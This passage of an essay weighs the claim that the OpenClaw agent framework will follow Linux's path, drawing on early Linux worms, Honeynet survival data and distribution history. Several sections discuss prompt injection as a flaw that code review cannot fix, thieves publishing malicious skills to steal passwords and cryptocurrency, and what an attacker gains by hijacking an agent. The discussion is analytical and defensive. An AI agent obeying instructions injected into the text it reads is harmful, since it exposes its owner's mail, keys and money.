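The comparison with early Linux combines three predictions: agents will become shared infrastructure, open development will make them safe, and ordinary people will adopt them as hobbyists have. Any one could come true without the others.

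### From a hobby to an industry

On 25 August 1991, Torvalds told an online group for users of Minix, a small teaching system, that he was writing a free operating system. In his post, *What would you like to see most in minix?* (Torvalds, 1991), he called it "just a hobby, won't be big and professional like gnu", referring to GNU, an older project to build a complete free system. He asked which features people wanted but did not promise to add them.

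Torvalds aimed his October 1991 announcement of a later version of Linux at programmers. In *Linus Torvalds’ Linux 0.02 Release Post from 1991*, he asked whether readers missed the days "when men were men and wrote their own device drivers", and offered them a system to modify for their own needs. A device driver is the code that lets an operating system use a piece of hardware.

In January 1992 Andrew Tanenbaum, the professor who wrote Minix, criticized Linux's design in a message headed "LINUX is obsolete", which O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) reprints. His main objections were that Linux put nearly the whole system into one large program, when researchers had concluded that small separate parts were better, and that it was tied to a single family of Intel processors. Torvalds conceded much of the first point. He wrote that he would not have started if GNU's own kernel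 had been ready, but that "linux wins heavily on points of being available now". Tanenbaum predicted, perhaps half in jest, that in five years everyone would be running free GNU on a much faster kind of computer.

Tanenbaum was wrong about what people would use. As a participant from Georgia Tech explained at the time, most users don't care whether a system's internals are outdated, as long as it does what they need. OpenClaw's supporters can fairly take encouragement from this, because many experts have criticised its design too. The analyst firm Gartner called it "insecure by default". But the 1992 argument was about elegance and portability, so its outcome doesn't show that experts are usually wrong about danger.

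The Linux kernel alone was of little use to most people, who also needed dozens of other programs and had to find, compile and fit them together. Distributions solved this by packaging everything so that it could be installed together. According to IT Pro's *Debian and the grass roots of Linux*, Owen Le Blanc assembled an early one at the Manchester Computing Centre in February 1992, and the Softlanding Linux System (SLS) followed later that year.

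In *The Debian Linux Manifesto*, Murdock (1994) called SLS possibly "the most bug-ridden and badly maintained Linux distribution available", and possibly also the most used. He complained that companies sold copies to newcomers, advertised features that did not work, and spent the profits on more advertising. Few developers wanted to maintain a distribution, he wrote, because the work was "neither easy nor glamorous". According to Debian, Murdock had founded the project in August 1993 to maintain a distribution openly, and the Free Software Foundation, GNU's sponsor, paid for a year of the work from November 1994.

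Large sums of money went into Linux at the end of the 1990s. Red Hat, which sold a Linux distribution and support for it, went public in August 1999. In December 2000, IBM announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. By then, companies had strong commercial reasons to fix Linux's many problems.

### Default installations and the worms of 2001

A service is a program that waits for other machines to connect to it, for example to share files or print. Linux distributions around 2000 often started several services automatically, whether or not the owner needed them, and each one gave attackers a possible way in.

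CERT/CC's *Widespread Exploitation of rpc.statd and wu-ftpd Vulnerabilities* (September 2000) warned of automated attacks on two network services. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, found that a large majority of the compromised machines ran Red Hat Linux. It partly blamed "insecure default configurations", because the installer often switched on rpc.statd, which helps machines share files. In one incident, attackers assembled more than 560 machines at 220 sites into a network for flooding other computers with traffic.

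The next step was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Ramen appeared in January 2001 and attacked three common services, one each for file sharing, file transfer and printing. CERT/CC's *Widespread Compromises via "ramen" Toolkit* (2001) describes how it took full control of a machine, replaced the home pages of any websites hosted there, and began scanning for more machines to attack. It also disabled the services it had come through. InternetNews' *Linux Worm On the Loose* put the number of infected servers in the hundreds or possibly thousands.

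Red Hat had published fixes for the flaws in early October, more than three months earlier. The trouble was that many owners had not installed them. On a Debian mailing list, one user's advice in *Ramen Net Worm alert!* (2001) was to type "apt-get update" and "you're safe". (That command only refreshes the list of available software, and a second one installs it, so even helpful advice could leave a beginner exposed.)

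Lion followed in March 2001 and did more damage. It attacked BIND, software that translates website names into network addresses. According to a SANS Institute alert, which Lorenzini (2001) passed on to Linux kernel developers in *Linux Worm (fwd)*, Lion sent each machine's password file to an outside address, opened hidden ways back in and disabled the system's logs. Olavsrud (2001) reported in *Worm Targeting Linux Could Cause Serious Damage* that SANS had recorded about 49,000 scans for vulnerable machines in two days. The BIND flaw had been public for less than eight weeks, and the alert already linked to fixes from four distributors.

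In both cases, open development had produced fixes before the worms appeared, but the fixes didn't protect machines whose owners never installed them. An article that Linux Today excerpted during the Ramen outbreak urged administrators to stop putting Linux servers on the internet "in a default installation".

### How long an unpatched system lasted

The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, measured the danger by connecting decoy computers to the internet. The Register (2001) reports that between April and December 2000, attackers attacked seven default installations of Red Hat 6.2 within three days of their being connected. The project concluded that such a server would survive for less than 72 hours. The fastest break-in took 15 minutes, according to *In War Against Cyberspace Intruders, Knowledge Is Power* (Schneier, 2001).

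Four years later, the Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2004) reported that the life expectancy of an unpatched Linux system had risen from 72 hours to three months. This is probably the most striking figure supporting the view that open systems become more secure over time, but it is somewhat misleading.

The researchers had put 19 unpatched Linux machines online, and attackers broke into only four. Three months is the average survival time of those four. The other 15 had been running for an average of 4.46 months and were still intact when the researchers wrote their report, so leaving them out makes Linux look weaker than it was. If the risk of a break-in stays constant over time, a better estimate divides the total time online by the number of break-ins:

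(4 × 3.0 + 15 × 4.46) / 4 ≈ 20 months

This estimate is very rough because it is based on only four break-ins. The true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about eight months to six years. Even eight months is far longer than 72 hours, so the improvement was real and probably larger than the headline figure.

The two measurements still differ in important ways. The report dates the 72-hour figure to 2001 or 2002, but the data come from 2000. None of the 2004 machines ran Red Hat 6.2, so the comparison is between older and newer software, both unpatched. The researchers had also made the 2004 machines easier to attack. They switched on extra services, usually had to open the firewall by hand, and gave some machines easily guessed passwords. Guessed passwords accounted for two of the four break-ins.

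In *Linux Security*, Schneier drew a different conclusion from the same report: "the hackers aren't bothering with Linux". Windows had far more users, so attackers gained more by writing worms for it. According to SC Media's *Honeypot Project finds decline in Linux attacks*, the project's president, Lance Spitzner, agreed that this was part of the explanation but also thought Linux had become dramatically more secure.

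The report has some evidence for separating the two explanations, in its results for machines that were online for at least two months:

| System | Machines | Broken into | Known security advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat 7.3 | 5 | 3 | 584 |
| Red Hat 9.0 | 8 | 1 | 285 |
| Fedora Core 1 | 2 | 0 | 127 |
| Solaris 8 and 9 | 4 | 3 | Not given |

Older versions of Linux did worse than newer ones, although a lack of interest from attackers should have protected them all. The newer versions may have been designed more safely, or attackers may just have had longer to study the old ones. Solaris, a commercial system from Sun Microsystems, is a more useful comparison. It was also much less common than Windows, yet three of the four Solaris machines were compromised in under three weeks. Solaris started more services by default than Linux did and had no simple firewall. The researchers themselves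 say that four machines are too few to settle anything, but the result suggests that defaults mattered and that being uncommon was not enough to protect a system.

Most of the improvements the researchers list reached owners without their asking. New versions started fewer services, included a firewall that blocked incoming connections, and limited what an attacker could do after breaking into a service. The researchers had not tested how much each change contributed. Distributions also had security teams that issued fixes for all the software they packaged, and later made it possible to install those fixes automatically, which dealt with the delay that had helped Ramen and Lion spread.

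### Agents as shared infrastructure

Supporters of the comparison often cite how quickly OpenClaw has grown. GitHub calls it the fastest-growing project in its history. Huang said OpenClaw took weeks to reach a level of adoption that Linux did not reach in three decades. *OpenClaw is Emerging as Linux for Agents* (2026), from the venture capital firm Mayfield, gives the figures as one month for OpenClaw and 15 years for Linux.

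Mayfield at least says that it is comparing GitHub stars. But GitHub opened in 2008, when Linux was 17 years old and already ran much of the internet. Kernel developers also work mainly by email and keep only a copy of the code on GitHub. Mayfield must be counting its month from the craze of late January, since OpenClaw's first code dates from November. The star counts show that OpenClaw became famous faster than Linux, at a time when fame spreads faster, but they don't show that anyone depends on it.

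Software becomes infrastructure when other software depends on it. Linux did so partly because websites used it together with Apache, MySQL and PHP, three free programs for serving pages, storing data and generating content. Mayfield expects a similar group of products to form around OpenClaw, for jobs such as proving an agent's identity, paying for its purchases and recording what it does. Mayfield invests in start-ups, so it has something to gain, as Nvidia does.

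There are signs of this. NemoClaw and several Chinese products are built on OpenClaw, and the foundation has convened councils on agent identity, evaluation and business use, OpenClaw reports. But most of the rival projects mentioned earlier are new programs in other languages that share OpenClaw's ideas and skill formats rather than its code. An operating system kernel is hard to replace because it has to support thousands of hardware devices. Steinberger built the first version of OpenClaw in about an hour, and although it now does vastly more, a competitor can copy the parts people like.

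The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comments illustrate the difference between the idea of a personal agent and a product such as OpenClaw. Willison (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy talks about "Claws"*, quotes him describing such programs as "a new layer on top of LLM agents" (agents built on large language models). But Karpathy was suspicious of running OpenClaw itself and more interested in the smaller NanoClaw. Linux offers a precedent in SLS, which was perhaps the most popular way to get Linux in 1994 but disappeared while Linux flourished.

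Choosing Linux as the comparison also assumes success from the start. GNU's kernel, the Hurd, was also open and had a famous sponsor and a design that Tanenbaum preferred, but it never came into wide use. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, launched an open phone system in 2013 and gave up on it within about three years. AutoGPT faded within months. In the first year of each project, its openness and early following would not have shown whether it would succeed. OpenClaw's supporters can answer that, unlike AutoGPT, it has outlasted its own craze, and that companies are paying for its upkeep. That makes survival more likely, but OpenClaw has a record of only one year, compared with 35 for Linux.

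#### Dependence on the AI labs

Most OpenClaw users rent the model that makes the agent's decisions, so unlike early Linux users, they depend on a company that can raise the price or withdraw the model, as Anthropic's customers found in April.

Early Linux did depend on a proprietary product, however, because Torvalds wrote it for Intel's 386 processor, whose design was no more open than Claude's. OpenClaw is less tied to one supplier than Linux was in 1991, since changing models takes a new setting and an access key, while moving Linux to another processor took months of programming. David Bader, a data scientist quoted in the CNBC report *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026), expects models to become interchangeable: "The models become the engine; the agent framework becomes the car."

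The reply is good but incomplete. Intel could not repossess a processor or make it more expensive to run after someone had bought it. Intel also was not the main seller of a rival operating system, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell their own agents. Models are also less interchangeable than in Bader's image, because some resist hostile instructions much better than others. Open-weight models on the owner's machine are the closest equivalent to a 386 on the desk, and they would remove this objection if they became good enough for the work and cheap enough to run at home.

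#### Who pays for the upkeep

OpenClaw attracted paid staff and corporate sponsorship much earlier in its life than Linux did. In 1992 Torvalds told Tanenbaum that he worked on Linux unpaid, in his own time, and serious corporate money took most of the decade to arrive. OpenClaw had a paid staff within nine months. Red Hat, whose default installation was the standard example of an easy target for attackers in 2000, became a sponsor in September.

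OpenClaw's sponsors may have less lasting reasons to support it than Linux's did. Red Hat's customers in 2000 paid it to keep their Linux servers working, so its income depended on the quality of the software. OpenAI can sell as many tokens through its own agents as through OpenClaw, and may one day prefer to sell them that way. Nvidia's interest looks more durable because it sells chips whichever agent wins, but for the same reason it doesn't need OpenClaw in particular. The foundation's best protection is to have many sponsors, so that it can survive losing one.

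### Whether open development will make agents safe

OpenClaw has many flaws of the kind that Linux distributors learned to deal with. A sender-name check that anyone can pass and a control page that exposes its token are coding mistakes, and outsiders have found and publicly reported hundreds of these. This part of OpenClaw should therefore become more secure. It also starts from a better position than Red Hat 6.2 did, because its gateway is private by default.

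The history of Linux is less encouraging about how quickly security improvements reach users. Making code public also does not guarantee that anyone will check it for flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until April 2014. It could expose passwords and encryption keys on a large share of the world's websites. The OpenSSL project had very little funding at the time, although some of the world's richest companies used its software.

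Linux distributors could also make their defaults safer without inconveniencing most users. Most people who installed Red Hat never used rpc.statd, so they lost nothing when it stopped starting automatically. The equivalent default in OpenClaw is unrestricted access to shell commands, which many owners would miss.

Android, which is built on Linux, offers a partial answer to this problem. It keeps each app in its own restricted area and requires the user's permission before an app can use the camera or read contacts. Billions of people accept these limits and still find their phones useful. The same arrangement would suit an agent less well, because an agent needs access to several apps at once, but Android is still a better model for a household agent than a Linux server is. The restrictions came from Google, which imposed them on developers. Hobbyists improving the kernel would not have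 produced them alone.

#### A flaw with no patch

Like prompt injection, the three flaws that Ramen used let an attacker hide instructions in text that should have been treated only as data. All three were "format string" errors. Some functions in the C programming language take a template and some data, and treat certain codes in the template as instructions. Programmers had carelessly passed text from strangers as the template, so the function would carry out any codes an attacker put in it.

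Programmers fixed these errors the same way as the database flaw described earlier, by passing the stranger's text separately as data. OpenClaw's developers can't do this for prompt injection. That is the most serious weakness in the claim that open systems become more secure. Thousands of people reading OpenClaw's code won't find the cause of prompt injection there, because it lies in how the model works, and most users' models aren't open.

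A defender of the comparison could reply that Linux never solved its equivalent of prompt injection either, which is attackers tricking users. The 2004 Honeynet report noted that attackers were turning from machines to the people using them, through fake emails and websites. People still fall for these tricks, but email remains useful because filters catch most of the fraud, banks limit the losses, and people get a little better at noticing. Prompt injection may also become manageable without being solved.

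This reply is convincing as a forecast that people will learn to live with the problem, but it does not support the original claim. The protection would come from model training, limits on access and refunds, most of which have little to do with whether the harness is open.

#### What attackers can get, and who they are

The Honeynet decoys were machines "of little perceived value", and attackers mostly wanted them as computers they could use to relay chat traffic, run other attacks or host fake banking pages. An attacker who takes over a personal agent also gets its owner's mail, access keys and contacts, and a program that can use them. Mayfield, in an otherwise enthusiastic essay, says the main difference from Linux is that "agents are taking action". The Honeynet researchers expected valuable systems to be compromised sooner than their decoys were, so even their corrected figure should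 not reassure someone whose agent can reach a bank account.

A family can greatly reduce what an attacker could steal by giving its agent a new mailbox and a prepaid card. If it also keeps the gateway closed, it is better placed in this respect than a company running a public web server in 2000, which had to let strangers connect to its machine.

Attackers have changed as well. Linux Today's *Net worm hobbles Linux servers* excerpts a report that attributed the Ramen worm to "script kiddies", vandals who assemble tools that others have written. Spitzner thought the worm was not very dangerous. Linux was more than nine years old by then, though it had been attacked before. OpenClaw was about nine weeks old when thieves began publishing malicious skills to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. It has not had years to mature quietly among people who understood it.

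If Schneier was right that attackers neglected Linux because Windows had more users, early Linux is an even less reassuring precedent for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is the most widely used personal agent that people host themselves, so attackers gain the most by targeting it. Defenders, however, are much faster than they were in Linux's early years. ClawHub had automated malware scanning within weeks of the first malicious skills, and AI tools now find flaws that would once have gone unnoticed for years. But attackers can use those tools too, and even a fix released within a day protects only the people who install it.

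#### The missing distribution

Distributions such as Debian made most of the choices that protected Linux users. Torvalds and his colleagues wrote the kernel, while the distributions chose the defaults, tested the parts together and sent out updates. Each distribution could suit a different group of people. OpenClaw's foundation does nearly all of this itself for tinkerers, businesses and beginners, so the defaults that businesses and beginners get also have to satisfy tinkerers.

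Murdock's complaint about SLS would apply today to a company that promises beginners an easy assistant and sells them a badly configured OpenClaw. Someone could also apply his remedy, since the licence permits it, by maintaining a household version with the sandbox on, a short list of checked skills and automatic updates, and leaving the original to people who want full control. NemoClaw comes closest to this, but Nvidia designed it mainly for companies. The work would be as unglamorous as Murdock found it in 1994, and families are unlikely to pay much for it.

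### Ordinary users

Linux's first users could write device drivers or wanted to learn how. By the time people without such skills depended on it, companies were running it for them. OpenClaw, by contrast, reached beginners within weeks. The UN University essay celebrates this, although it also quotes Shadow's warning about the command line.

This part of the comparison also depends on ordinary people having chosen Linux, and few did. Linux runs nearly all the largest websites and most of the world's phones, but only a few per cent of desktop computers, the one place where people would have had to choose and install it themselves. Hobbyists predicted for years that the public would adopt it on the desktop, but the public got it on phones from Google and Samsung, usually without knowing it.

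OpenClaw has some advantages that desktop Linux lacked. Most computers came with Windows, and people who switched to Linux lost programs they relied on. People who install OpenClaw keep the same computer and talk to the agent through a chat app they already use. OpenClaw also became easier to set up in ten months than Linux did in its first several years, and some manufacturers already sell machines with it installed.

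But people usually use the software that comes with a device rather than add their own, and phones already come with Siri or Gemini, which Apple and Google can turn into agents with an update. Bhatia, who hopes that open agents will flourish, accepts that for people without the skill or the wish to maintain one, a packaged commercial product "is exactly the right path forward". If agents spread as Linux did, most families will use one that a large company configures and controls. It may contain open code, and hobbyists may well have tried its best features first.
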